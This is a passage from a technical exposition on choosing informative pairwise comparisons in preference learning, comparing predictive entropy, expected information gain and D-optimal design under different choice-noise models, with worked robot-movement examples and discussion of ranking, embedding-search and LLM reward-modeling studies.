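In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues compared predictive entropy and committee votes with BALD on three artificial classification problems. The first had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, and the second had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary. The third resembled a checkerboard, to test whether a learner could find separate regions of the same class.

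Predictive entropy and committee votes did poorly on the dataset with the noisy block, where labels stay unpredictable no matter how many the learner collects. On the checkerboard dataset, which had no noise, predictive entropy and BALD were equivalent, as their formulas imply.

The differences were smaller on real datasets. The paper compared methods by how many more labels than BALD each needed to reach 97.5% of the predictive performance available from the whole pool of data. Predictive entropy and votes typically needed only somewhat more. On many individual datasets predictive entropy did just as well as BALD, and the paper takes this as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Leaving out the noise term does little harm when there is little noise, so how much it matters for human preferences depends on how noisy people's choices are.

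The count of extra labels covers only the classification problems. The preference experiments used three regression datasets, *cpu*, *cart* and *kinematics*, with the numerical values converted into comparisons between items. The paper reports clear gains over random selection. On one of the three datasets, BALD did badly on the first few queries, perhaps because the settings that control how smooth the reward function is were fixed. The paper suggests picking the first few queries at random. No person made these comparisons, and if the item with the larger value always won, the answers had no noise, so these datasets could hardly show how much the noise term helps.

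### A 2026 test on ranking

A more recent comparison comes from educational assessment, where teachers judge pairs of essays and a model turns the judgements into a ranking. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated this task with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item. The items' true abilities had a spread of 15 points. In a comparison, each item's performance varied around its true ability with standard deviation σ, and the item with the higher performance won. The simulations covered values of σ from almost zero to 10, with 50 repeats of every setting. Even at σ = 10, the better of two randomly chosen items wins about 81% of the time, compared with 50% if the outcome were random.

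One study compared six ways of choosing the next pair: at random, without repeats, by entropy, and by three rules that look one answer ahead. Error was the share of item pairs that the final ranking put in the wrong order. Entropy was the best rule at every noise level up to σ = 5, but its lead shrank as the noise grew. At σ = 10, a look-ahead rule called KG-SSR did better. KG-SSR picks the pair expected to do most to spread out the estimated abilities relative to the uncertainty about them. The study's suggested explanation is that, at high noise, entropy selection picks pairs whose answers are uncertain because of the noise itself.

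This fits the argument against dropping the noise term, but it matters which entropy the paper used. The paper calls this rule pairwise entropy and gives no formula for it, only the property that it is highest when the probability that one item beats the other is 0.5. Elsewhere, it uses the same symbol for two different probabilities. One is the chance, including the noise, that the first item wins the next comparison, and its entropy is the predictive entropy. The other is the chance that the first item really is better, and its entropy is the vote entropy of a very large committee.

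These two readings can lead to different choices. Suppose the learner believes that the gap in pair A has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the gap in pair B has mean 1 and standard deviation 2.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first item wins the next comparison | 52% | 65% |
| Entropy of that chance (predictive entropy) | 0.998 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Chance that the first item is really better | 84% | 69% |
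| Entropy of that chance (vote entropy) | 0.63 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.002 bits | 0.31 bits |

Predictive entropy selects pair A, which would provide almost no information, while vote entropy selects pair B. The authors' explanation of the result at σ = 10 suggests that they used predictive entropy, but the paper does not confirm this. Either way, the rule does not subtract answer noise, so it is not expected information gain. BALD, which does subtract it, was not among the six rules. The study therefore cannot show whether the entropy rule would have stayed in the lead if it had subtracted the noise.

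The older model that Jayasinghe and colleagues used as a baseline comes from Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2024), *A Bayesian active learning approach to comparative judgement within education assessment*. It keeps a separate belief about each pair's win probability and selects the pair whose belief has the highest differential entropy. The paper calls this predictive entropy, but it measures uncertainty about the probability, not about the answer. A pair that nobody has judged scores 0 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), and a pair that has split 9–9 scores about −0.80, although the next answer is equally likely to go either way in both cases. The rule therefore separates ignorance from noise, but judging one pair doesn't change the model's beliefs about any other. Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that entropy selection may waste a question on two items that have never been compared,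 even when results against other items already show which is better. That warning applies to this baseline, but much less to their own Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a single score, so each answer also informs its predictions for other pairs.

Entropy selection held up better against noise in other parts of the study. At σ = 10, it was still clearly better than KG-SSR at recovering the probability of each item holding each rank, rather than a single best ranking. A separate test used 10 items and 100 comparisons, with some outcomes replaced by coin tosses. With no coin tosses at σ = 10, the median error was 7% for KG-SSR and 9% for entropy. But entropy still reached an error of 10% or less when a fifth of the outcomes were coin tosses, whereas KG-SSR did so only when none were.

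The look-ahead rule closest to expected information gain picks the pair with the largest expected reduction in the average entropy of the items' ranks. At σ = 5 it was the worst of the look-ahead rules. The paper suggests that it exploited its current beliefs too heavily and that plain entropy selection explored more. But with 15 items, the rank-entropy rule tried 99% of the possible pairs and plain entropy selection only 49%, which suggests otherwise. Approximation error may be a better explanation, because the rule has to estimate a new posterior for each possible answer to every candidate pair, a step that BALD avoids.

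The ranking task also suits entropy selection. An error in the order of two nearly equal items counts as much as any other error, so a learner gains by asking about close pairs. With at most 25 items, there are no more than 300 pairs, and few of them are almost identical. A robot that searches hundreds of thousands of generated pairs will find many near-duplicates, and predictive entropy would give them close to the maximum score.

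## How near-ties and clear-cut comparisons are ranked

The five plate-carrying queries show how much the ranking depends on the criterion. The learner gives the speed-lover and the clearance-lover equal probability, and β = 1.

| Query | Gap for speed-lover, clearance-lover | Predicted P(first) | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected answer noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
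|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0, 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q2 | +3, −3 | 50% | 1 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| Q3 | +0.5, −0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| Q4 | +3, +3 | 95% | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Q5 | +0.5, +3 | 79% | 0.746 | 0.616 | 0.130 | 0.335 |

Predictive entropy and volume removal give Q1, Q2 and Q3 the same top score, while expected information gain spreads their scores across almost its whole range. In Q1 both kinds of person choose either option with equal probability, so the answer gives no information about which kind the learner is dealing with. In Q2 the two kinds strongly prefer different options, so one answer is nearly enough to tell them apart. In Q3 they also prefer different options, but so weakly that the answers are mostly noise. Separate answers together give at most the sum of their individual information, so matching the expected information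 from one answer to Q2 takes at least 17 answers to Q3.

Q4 is the sort of clear-cut comparison people mean when they call obvious questions a waste of time. Both kinds of person pick the first movement 95% of the time, so even a surprising answer doesn't help tell them apart.

Predictive entropy is still useful as an upper bound on the expected information gain. The expected gain is 72% of this bound for Q2, 17% for Q5 and only 4% for Q3.

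### Why Q5 beats Q3

Q5 provides three times as much information as Q3, even though the two kinds of person prefer the same movement in Q5 and different movements in Q3.

A question can help identify which type of person is answering even if both types favor the same option, as long as they choose it at different rates. The rates are 62% and 38% in Q3, a gap of 24 points, and 62% and 95% in Q5, a gap of 33 points. It also matters where the rates fall. Someone who turns down the first movement in Q5 is eight times as likely to be a speed-lover as a clearance-lover, while neither answer to Q3 shifts the odds by more than a factor of 1.65.

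Other things being equal, a query provides more information when the hypotheses disagree about the winner. The two gaps in Q5 are 2.5 apart, compared with 1 in Q3. A query with gaps of +1.25 and −1.25 would have the same 2.5 difference as Q5 but would provide 0.235 bits, nearly twice as much. The choice curve is steepest at a gap of zero, so a given difference between the hypotheses' gaps changes the choice probabilities most there.

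### Three ways to reach 50:50

A query can have a predicted answer of 50:50 because the options are nearly identical, because the person is known to be indifferent between two quite different options, or because plausible hypotheses strongly favor different options. The query is worth asking only in the last case.

Bıyık and colleagues' plate speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second are nearly identical, so their rewards differ very little whatever speed the person prefers.

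Known indifference arises once the learner has collected some answers. For example, one path may pass to the left of the table and the other to the right, when earlier answers have shown that the person does not care about the side. Or the learner may have worked out how much clearance the person would give up for extra speed, and then offer exactly that exchange. The options look very different, but every remaining hypothesis gives them similar values. A rule against showing similar movements would not exclude these comparisons, and making the options more distinct does not fix the problem.

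Q2 is the case of open disagreement. To compare the three, suppose each pair differs on a single feature and the learner's belief about that feature's value per unit is Gaussian with mean zero. The standard deviation of the gap is then the size of the difference times the standard deviation of that value.

| Near-tie | Size of the difference | Uncertainty about value per unit | Standard deviation of the gap | Expected information gain (bits) |
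|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Known indifference | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Open disagreement | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.48 |

Predictive entropy is exactly 1 bit in all three rows, but the information gain is high only when the options differ substantially and it is uncertain what that difference is worth to the person.

### When the learner is already fairly sure

A simple approximation helps explain the ranking once the learner has a reasonable idea of the gap. Suppose its belief about the gap has mean m and a small variance v, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability at m. The Bradley–Terry curve has slope p(1 − p) there, so the predicted choice probability has a variance of about (p(1 − p))² v across the learner's hypotheses.

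Dividing this by 2p(1 − p), as in the earlier approximation for hypotheses that nearly agree, gives

EIG ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · v nats

Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p = 0.5, and v measures how unsure the learner is about this gap.

A closely related formula holds up for longer. Slides from Stanford's course on learning from preferences derive it by treating the belief about the weights as a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. If x is the difference between the two options' features, then v = xᵀΣx, and an answer increases the logarithm of the determinant of the inverse covariance by

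log(1 + p(1 − p) · v)

The Gaussian's entropy falls by half of this. Statisticians call the rule that maximises this fall D-optimal design. For small v, the fall is the same as the approximation above. The table shows both alongside the exact values.

| Query | m | v | ½ p(1 − p) v (bits) | ½ log(1 + p(1 − p) v) (bits) | Exact gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
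| Q5 | 1.75 | 1.56 | 0.142 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Q2 | 0 | 9 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.725 |

The simple rule gives Q2 more than one bit, which is impossible for a question with two answers. The logarithm grows more slowly, but it also has no upper limit. It can badly underestimate the gain too. Suppose the learner's belief about the gap has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 6. Plugging in the mean gives a 99.8% probability for the likelier answer, and the estimated gain is 0.06 bits. But the gap has a 16% chance of being negative, so averaging over the belief lowers that probability to about 83%, and the actual gain is about 0.47 bits. These formulas suit a learner that is refining an estimate. Early on, when the sign of the gap is still very uncertain, averaging over posterior samples is safer.

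### Equal uncertainty and unequal uncertainty

If v is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on p(1 − p), so the near-tie ranks first. Its score is about five and a half times that of a comparison with a mean gap of 3.

In the Rasch model, used in educational testing, a student with ability U answers a question of easiness V correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(U + V))). One more unit of ability always adds one unit to U + V, so uncertainty about U affects this sum equally for every question. The information in an answer is then p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, so the best next question is the one the student has an even chance of getting right. Chess ratings are similar, because each player has a single rating and the probable result of a match depends on the difference between the two ratings. If all ratings are equally uncertain, the best policy is to match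 players with close ratings.

By contrast, a learner comparing a robot's movements can choose how much they differ. Doubling every difference in features doubles the mean gap but quadruples v. With the noise standard deviation set to 1, the Gaussian closed form that Houlsby and colleagues derived for the probit model gives the following gains.

| Mean gap m | Variance v | Predicted P(first) | Expected information gain (bits) |
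|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.278 |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 0.226 |
| 2 | 1 | 92% | 0.120 |
| 2 | 4 | 81% | 0.380 |

At a variance of 1, the gain falls steadily as the comparison becomes more clear-cut. Doubling every difference in the pair with mean 1 and variance 1 produces the pair in the last row. The answer becomes more predictable, but the gain rises considerably and exceeds that of the perfect tie in the first row. A learner that ranked these four queries by predictive entropy would put the last pair third, although it has the highest gain.

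Under this model, further increasing the difference between the two options keeps raising the information gain, which approaches 0.63 bits. The learner is 84% sure of the preference's direction, and with a very large difference the person's choice would reveal that direction without error. This assumes that the person's noise stays the same however different the options are, and that such extreme movements exist.

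### When only the strength of a preference is unknown

Making two options more different stops helping if the learner already knows which direction the person prefers. Suppose the learner is certain that the person likes clearance but doesn't know how strongly. The gap in value between the options is θz, where θ is the unknown strength and z is the extra clearance of the first option.

Fisher information measures how sharply an answer's probability responds to a change in the unknown, and its inverse is roughly the variance left per answer after many answers. For a Bradley–Terry choice it is

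I(θ) = p(1 − p) z²

A small z makes the answer depend very little on θ. If z is very large, the person picks the first option whatever θ is. To find the best value, set the derivative with respect to z to zero. Since the logarithm of p(1 − p) falls at a rate of tanh(gap/2) as the gap grows, the condition is

gap × tanh(gap / 2) = 2

The solution is a gap of about 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. The next table shows how many answers the learner needs to estimate the strength with a standard error of 20%.

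| Gap | P(better option) | Gap² × p(1 − p) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 426 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 57 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 88 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 282 |

A coin-toss question has no value for estimating strength, because its gap is zero at any strength. The learner estimates strength from how often the person makes a mistake, so it needs a question on which mistakes are uncommon but do happen. Setting the gap to 2.4 requires a guess at the strength being estimated, but the information peak is broad, so the guess can be rough. The same calculation applies to estimating β, because β multiplies the gap just as θ does.

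When a reward has several weights, both cases occur at once. In some directions the learner doesn't know the sign of a trade-off, so it should compare widely different options whose predicted answer is 50:50. In the direction of its current best estimate, it knows the sign but not the strength, so a fairly clear-cut comparison is better.

### Splitting the belief along its widest direction

*Active Embedding Search via Noisy Paired Comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for selecting comparisons on which there is open disagreement. It models psychology experiments, search, advertising and recommender systems by representing the items and the user as points in a space, where the user prefers items closer to their own point. The learner knows where the items are and locates the user by asking which of two items they prefer.

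An answer indicates on which side of a boundary the user lies. The boundary runs halfway between the two items, at right angles to the line joining them. Let the reward of an item be minus its squared distance from the user, w. The gap between items p and q is then

Δ = 2(p − q) · w − (|p|² − |q|²)

This is linear in w, and its slope grows with the distance between the items.

Under Canal and colleagues' rule, the learner looks for pairs whose predicted answer is 50:50 and picks the one whose gap has the greatest variance. For example, the learner might believe that a user's preferred speed is about 5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 splits the belief in half, and so does asking about 4 and 6. But the gap has a variance of 0.16 for the first pair and 16 for the second, and the expected gains are about 0.03 and 0.58 bits. In more than one dimension,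 choosing the greatest variance also favours boundaries that cut across the direction in which the learner is least sure.

Why should a 50:50 answer and a large variance guarantee information? In general they don't. If 99% of the belief is on a gap of exactly zero and the rest is split between +100 and −100, the answer is 50:50 and the variance is 100, but the gain is only 0.01 bits. Bradley–Terry answers rule out such beliefs, provided that the prior is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downwards everywhere, as a Gaussian's does. Each answer preserves this property. A log-concave belief about a gap with standard deviation s can never have a density above 1/s, so when s is large, only a small part of the belief can sit near zero, where the person would be guessing. Adding up the answer noise over that region gives

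EIG ≥ 1 − 4.75 / s bits

for any 50:50 question. With s = 20, the guarantee is 0.76 bits whatever the exact shape of the belief. Canal and colleagues prove a lower bound of this type, in which the guaranteed information rises with the variance.

A second rule replaces the 50:50 condition with one that takes less computation, which is that the boundary between the two answers must pass through the mean of the belief. If the belief is log-concave, each answer then has a predicted probability between 37% and 63%, so predictive entropy is at least about 0.95 bits. To score a pair, the learner needs only the mean and covariance of its belief, so it doesn't have to average over samples for every candidate.

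They also bound the number of questions the learner needs. No answer provides more than one bit, so halving the uncertainty in each of d dimensions takes at least d questions. Later on, noise limits how fast the uncertainty shrinks. In the speed example, each well-centred question about two speeds 2 metres per second apart adds about 4 to the inverse of the variance, so reaching a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 25 questions, and reaching 0.05 takes about 100.

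The experiments used simulated answers and items from Yummly Food-10k, a food dataset. The learner assumed the same kind of noise that produced the answers in some runs and a different kind in others. Both rules performed about as well as choosing questions directly by expected information gain, and better than random questions and earlier selection methods. This is good evidence that a balanced answer and a large variance capture most of what the full calculation measures, at least when the items' positions are known. Because the answers were simulated, the experiments do not show whether the noise in people's answers fits either model.

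### Moderate differences in language-model rewards

For reward models that score chatbot answers, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, a preprint later published as *Active Reward Modeling*, argue for comparisons with moderate reward differences. Their starting point is the Fisher information of a set of comparisons,

I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where x is the difference between the two answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents each text. A good set needs varied and large differences x and outcomes that are not too predictable. They compare a predictable outcome to a match between a world chess champion and a newcomer, which tells you little about either.

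A pair of answers with very different embeddings and nearly equal predicted rewards scores very well, because x is large and p(1 − p) is near its maximum. The formula therefore doesn't inherently favor a moderate reward gap over a zero gap. Moderate gaps score highest when large embedding differences tend to come with large reward differences, as they must in the direction of the current reward estimate.

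Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer of the reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Choosing the best set of pairs is a hard combinatorial problem, so they start from the whole pool and work out how much the determinant of I would respond to a small change in each pair's weight. Carrying out the differentiation gives each pair a score proportional to

p(1 − p) · xᵀ M⁻¹ x

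where M is the Fisher information of the whole pool. This has the form of the small-uncertainty rule. The matrix M⁻¹ takes the place of the covariance Σ, so a difference counts for more if it lies in a direction that the rest of the pool covers poorly. They call this method D-opt. A past-aware version also includes the information from labels already collected, which makes it a closer match to expected information gain.

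Their comparison covered eight methods, and several isolate one ingredient of the formula:

| Method | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Predicted answers close to 50:50, whatever the size of x |
| Maxdiff | The largest predicted reward differences |
| det(XtX) | Large and varied x, without the factor p(1 − p) |
| D-opt | Large and varied x, weighted by p(1 − p) |
| BatchBALD | High mutual information between a batch's answers and the parameters of a Bayesian neural network |

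In a small two-dimensional example, the true reward had two peaks, and the learner chose 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points in each of four rounds. Entropy chose points with similar rewards, and its choices looked much like random selection. Maxdiff repeatedly compared extreme points with many others. D-opt chose varied pairs and often compared several points with the same anchor.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and answers from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. Each round drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. The method under test chose between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs, and existing reward models labeled them in place of human annotators. The learned reward model, a small network on top of the embeddings, was then retrained on all the labels collected so far. The tests used 2,000 new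 prompts with 500 answers each, and measured how well the learned reward ranked the answers and how good its top choice was. Each experiment was run with five random seeds.

Across the models, datasets and batch sizes tested, both versions of D-opt outperformed the other methods and gave steadier results. They did better with small batches and frequent retraining, which takes only a few minutes of computing per round. The paper presents these results mainly as curves, so the size of their advantage is hard to quantify.

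The most relevant comparison here is between D-opt and det(XtX), which differ only in the factor p(1 − p). D-opt's lead over det(XtX) suggests that accounting for the predictability of the answer helps, and its lead over Entropy suggests that predictability alone is a poor guide. BatchBALD's weaker results are less evidence against mutual information than they may seem, since D-opt itself approximates information gain under a Gaussian belief. Shen and colleagues suggest that the full Bayesian network may do worse because it needs priors on all its layers, while their method fits the earlier layers and models uncertainty only in the last.

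The experiments also allowed comparisons across prompts, in which the annotator judges an answer to one question against an answer to another. Every method generally improved, and Entropy improved the most. The paper gives no reason for this, but a plausible one is that ten answers to the same prompt by the same model are often alike, so a 50:50 pair within a prompt is likely to be two near-duplicates. Answers to different prompts can have equal predicted rewards and still differ a great deal. Because the annotators were artificial, the experiments don't show whether people can sensibly make such comparisons. Artificial annotators also may not make mistakes in the way that people do.

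### Hard questions and easy questions

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue for asking about near-ties. They object that D-optimal design and G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance, take into account how wide the learner's uncertainty about a gap is but not where it lies. Suppose the learner knows that one gap lies between 1 and 5 and another between −0.5 and 0.5. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which answer people prefer. The second interval includes zero, so the learner doesn't yet know which answer people prefer. If the aim is to predict the winner of every pair, it is more useful to reduce the uncertainty about the second gap.

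Their aim differs from learning θ, and this changes how useful Q5 is. Both kinds of person prefer the first movement in Q5, so the answer can help show which kind of person is answering but adds nothing for someone who only wants to know which movement wins. Asking the hardest question is therefore a reasonable rule when the learner must order close pairs correctly, but it can take a great many answers. For a gap of 0.1, a majority vote needs about 1,100 answers to the same question to have a 95% chance of being right.

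Zhao and Jun's own formula offers a cheaper route. For a known reward θ, it spreads the questions so as to minimise, over all the pairs, the largest value of

(remaining uncertainty about the pair's gap) / |gap|

Small gaps dominate this ratio, so the learner mainly needs precision about them. But the uncertainty about a small gap also depends on the answers to all the other questions, weighted by the same p(1 − p) x xᵀ as before, so the learner can settle a close pair by asking about a different one. Suppose two answers differ by 0.1 on a single feature and the person's weight on that feature is 1. The person prefers the answer with more of the feature, and the learner can find this out from about ten comparisons of a pair that differs by a full unit on it.

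Zhao and Jun report that their methods, one based on this formula and one a simpler greedy rule, need fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. How far an easy comparison can replace a hard one depends on the features. If the reward is linear in them, the large difference and the small one must have the same sign. A learned embedding only approximates this linearity, and where the approximation fails, the learner needs a label for the close pair itself.

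## How the assumed choice noise changes the score

All the scores so far for the five plate-carrying queries assume a rationality of β = 1. Changing β can reverse the ranking of two queries even when the learner's beliefs about the person stay the same.

### β in both entropy terms

If P(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ(θ))) is the Boltzmann probability of choosing the first option, the expected information gain is

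EIG = h( E_θ[ P(θ) ] ) − E_θ[ h( P(θ) ) ]

As before, h is the coin entropy, and both terms depend on β. Raising β pushes every P(θ) towards 0 or 1, which always lowers the expected answer noise. Its effect on the predictive entropy depends on the query. If the hypotheses favour opposite options equally strongly, the predicted answer stays at 50:50 and the predictive entropy stays at 1 bit. If they favour the same option, the answer becomes more predictable and the predictive entropy also falls.

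Q3 has gaps of +0.5 for the speed-lover and −0.5 for the clearance-lover, and Q5 has gaps of +0.5 and +3.

| Query | β | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected answer noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 | 1 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Q3 | 6 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Q5 | 1 | 0.746 | 0.616 | 0.130 |
| Q5 | 6 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |

Q5 scores three times as high as Q3 at β = 1, the two are equal at a β of about 1.9, and Q3 scores thirty times as high as Q5 at β = 6. A person with β = 6 almost always picks the better movement, even when it is only slightly better, so Q3 separates the two kinds of person well. In Q5, both kinds now pick the first movement at least 95% of the time, so the answer does little to tell them apart.

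The two extremes of β correspond to two simpler criteria. When β is small, the gain is approximately

EIG ≈ β² Var(Δ) / (8 ln 2) bits

so the learner ranks queries by the variance of the gap, whether or not the hypotheses agree about the winner. The gap varies more in Q5 than in Q3, which is why Q5 wins at low β. When β is very large, the gain approaches the vote entropy, which is 1 bit for Q3 and zero for Q5.

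A setting of β = 6 has no meaning by itself, however, because choices cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, expresses this with Fisher information. If Δ and β are both unknown for a pair, the information matrix for the two of them is

p(1 − p) × [ β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ² ]

This matrix has rank one, so even unlimited answers to the same question can determine only the product βΔ, not β and Δ separately.

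A learner therefore has to fix the scale. In the plate example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, so β has a definite meaning and the learner could estimate it from how often the person makes mistakes. In their 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues also used true weight vectors of length 1 and left β out of the choice model, which amounts to setting it to 1. The size of the features then determines how noisy the simulated person is. Bıyık and colleagues rescaled the features to have unit variance under random robot actions, and a different rescaling would in effect have set a different β. They say in an appendix that learning β could make the features easier to design.

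### Probit noise and careless answers

Replacing the logistic curve with the probit curve hardly changes most scores once the two noise levels match. A bigger change comes from allowing for careless answers, in which the person presses a button without considering the options. If this happens on a fraction c of the questions, the choice model becomes

P(first) = c/2 + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−Δ))

With c = 10%, the person picks the worse option at least 5% of the time, however large the gap. The table uses β = 1 for the logistic curve and a noise level of 1.7 for the probit. The last row is a new comparison that both kinds of person find clear-cut, though one has a stronger preference.

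| Gaps | Logistic (bits) | Probit (bits) | Logistic, 10% careless (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3 (Q2) | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.555 |
| +0.5, +3 (Q5) | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| +0.5, −0.5 (Q3) | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| +3, +6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

Careless answers reduce the score of Q2 by about a quarter and that of the last comparison by about three-quarters. The last comparison loses more because all its information comes from occasional surprising choices, most of which are now accidents. Careless answers also limit the gain from any two-option question to 0.71 bits when c = 10%, compared with 1 bit under the pure logistic or probit model.

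The same allowance limits how far one answer can move the learner's beliefs. At β = 6, picking the second movement in Q5 multiplies the odds of "speed-lover" by about three million, because a clearance-lover would almost never pick it. Allowing for 10% careless answers reduces that factor to less than two.

The noise models differ most when the learner knows which option the person prefers but not how strongly. The next table extends the earlier calculation of how many answers it takes to estimate that strength with a standard error of 20%, assuming the learner knows the rate of careless answers.

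| Gap | Logistic | Probit | Logistic, 10% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 129 | 165 |
| 2.4 | 57 | 42 | 101 |
| 4 | 88 | 66 | 382 |
| 6 | 282 | 675 | about 7,000 |

The scores under logistic and probit noise are nearly equal at a gap of 1 but differ by more than a factor of two at a gap of 6, where genuine mistakes are much rarer under the probit. The best gap is about 2.4 for the logistic, 2.7 for the probit and just under 2 with careless answers. A designer who suspects carelessness should therefore use moderately clear comparisons, rather than very clear ones, to estimate strength.

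### When β is unknown

A learner that doesn't know β can keep a joint belief about θ and β and update it after every answer. It then has three reasonable choices for what counts as information. P denotes the probability of choosing the first option, given θ and β.

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Information about θ, with β averaged out | I(y; θ) = h( E[P] ) − E_θ[ h( E_β\|θ[P] ) ] |
| Information about θ, as if β were known | I(y; θ \| β) = E_β[ h( E_θ\|β[P] ) − E_θ\|β[ h(P) ] ] |
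| Information about θ and β jointly | I(y; θ, β) = h( E[P] ) − E[ h(P) ] |

Houlsby and colleagues give a formula for averaging out nuisance parameters, which are parameters the learner isn't interested in. Their examples are the settings that control how smooth a reward function is, but the formula also applies to β. It averages over β inside the entropy, so uncertainty about β counts as extra noise in the person's answer.

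In their 2019 appendix, Bıyık and colleagues derive the objective that treats β as known. For each value of β, they compute the information about θ that a learner who had been told that value would gain, and then average over the values. Their joint objective is the ordinary formula with the pair (θ, β) in place of θ. They describe it as an approximation that performs somewhat worse, because they only want to learn θ, but it takes much less computation. The known-β objective needs a fresh set of θ samples for every sampled β, so with 100 samples of each it requires 10,000 evaluations per possible answer, while the joint objective requires 100.

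The chain rule for mutual information relates the three:

I(y; θ, β) = I(y; θ) + I(y; β | θ) = I(y; β) + I(y; θ | β)

The joint objective is therefore never smaller than either of the others, and the excess is information about β. The other two differ by

I(y; θ | β) − I(y; θ) = I(θ; β | y) − I(θ; β)

If the learner's beliefs about θ and β are independent, as they usually are before any answers, the last term is zero and the known-β objective is at least as large as the one that averages β out. The known-β objective can then overestimate how much the learner will learn about θ, because it treats β as known when it isn't. Once answers have made the beliefs about θ and β dependent, either objective can be larger.

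To see which comparison each objective selects, suppose the plate-carrying robot thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 6, whichever kind of person it is serving. The table adds two comparisons, one closer to a tie than Q3 and one in which the first movement is slightly better for both kinds of person.

| Gaps | β averaged out (bits) | β treated as known (bits) | θ and β jointly (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
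| +0.5, −0.5 (Q3) | 0.254 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| +0.2, −0.2 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| +0.5, +3 (Q5) | 0.070 | 0.077 | 0.147 |
| +0.5, +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.130 |

Both kinds of person answer the last comparison identically, so it gives no information about θ, but it does give information about β because it shows how often the person misses a small improvement. The joint objective therefore scores it higher than the near-tie with gaps of ±0.2, while the other two objectives give it a score of zero.

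Many learners use the joint objective even though their designers didn't intend it. If β is fixed at 1 and the weight vector can have any length, the length has the same effect as β, so learning the weights means learning their direction and β together. Such a learner will use some of its questions to learn how consistent the person is. To avoid this, a designer can fix the length of the weight vector, keep β as a separate unknown and average over it.

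Averaging β out undermines the guarantee for greedy selection. The guarantee requires answers to be independent given θ alone, and they are not when β is unknown. Two questions can then give more information together than the sum of what each gives separately. In the example above, the last comparison yields no information about θ by itself and Q3 yields 0.254 bits, but asking both yields 0.271. A greedy learner that averages β out would not ask the last comparison first. The guarantee still holds for the joint and known-β objectives.

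Bıyık and colleagues tested the joint objective in four simulated robot tasks with 100 simulated users each. The unknown was the smallest reward difference a user can perceive, rather than β. This threshold governs how often the user gives an "about equal" answer. The learner did better when it knew the threshold. When it had to learn the threshold along with the weights, it still did better than a learner that offered no "about equal" answer. The result suggests that an extra noise parameter need not be a serious burden, though a threshold and an overall noise level may not be equally easy to learn.

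### Asking people how sure they are

So far β has been the same for every question, but the same person may be reliable on one pair and guess on another. To account for this, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, had people compare vibration patterns on a game controller and rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The rating sets the noise for that answer in a probit model. The noise is 9.0 for a rating of 1, 1.7 for a rating of 3 and 0.66 for a rating of 4, which correspond to a β of about 0.2, 1 and 2.6. At a rating of 5 it is 0.01, so only a small baseline term keeps the answer from counting as certain. A careless press with a rating of 5 would therefore badly distort the model's estimates, and Zhang and colleagues note that they do not model careless answers.

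The rating arrives only after the question, so it can't help choose that question. Selection uses expected information gain, computed with a single nominal noise level for every pair. The learner can therefore avoid pairs on which the person is likely to be unsure only by estimating that the gap between the two options is probably small.

In a study with 13 people, the learner asked each person 40 questions, which took about 13 minutes on average. It then correctly predicted 92.3% of choices on four further comparisons per person. One of the four was easy because it compared the pattern the model rated best with one it rated much worse. The study did not test a version of the learner that ignored the confidence ratings, so it does not show how much they contributed.

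### Options that are too close or too far apart

To use pair-dependent noise in selection, the learner has to predict it from the options. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) propose a confidence-aware response model for this purpose in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. They argue that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare.

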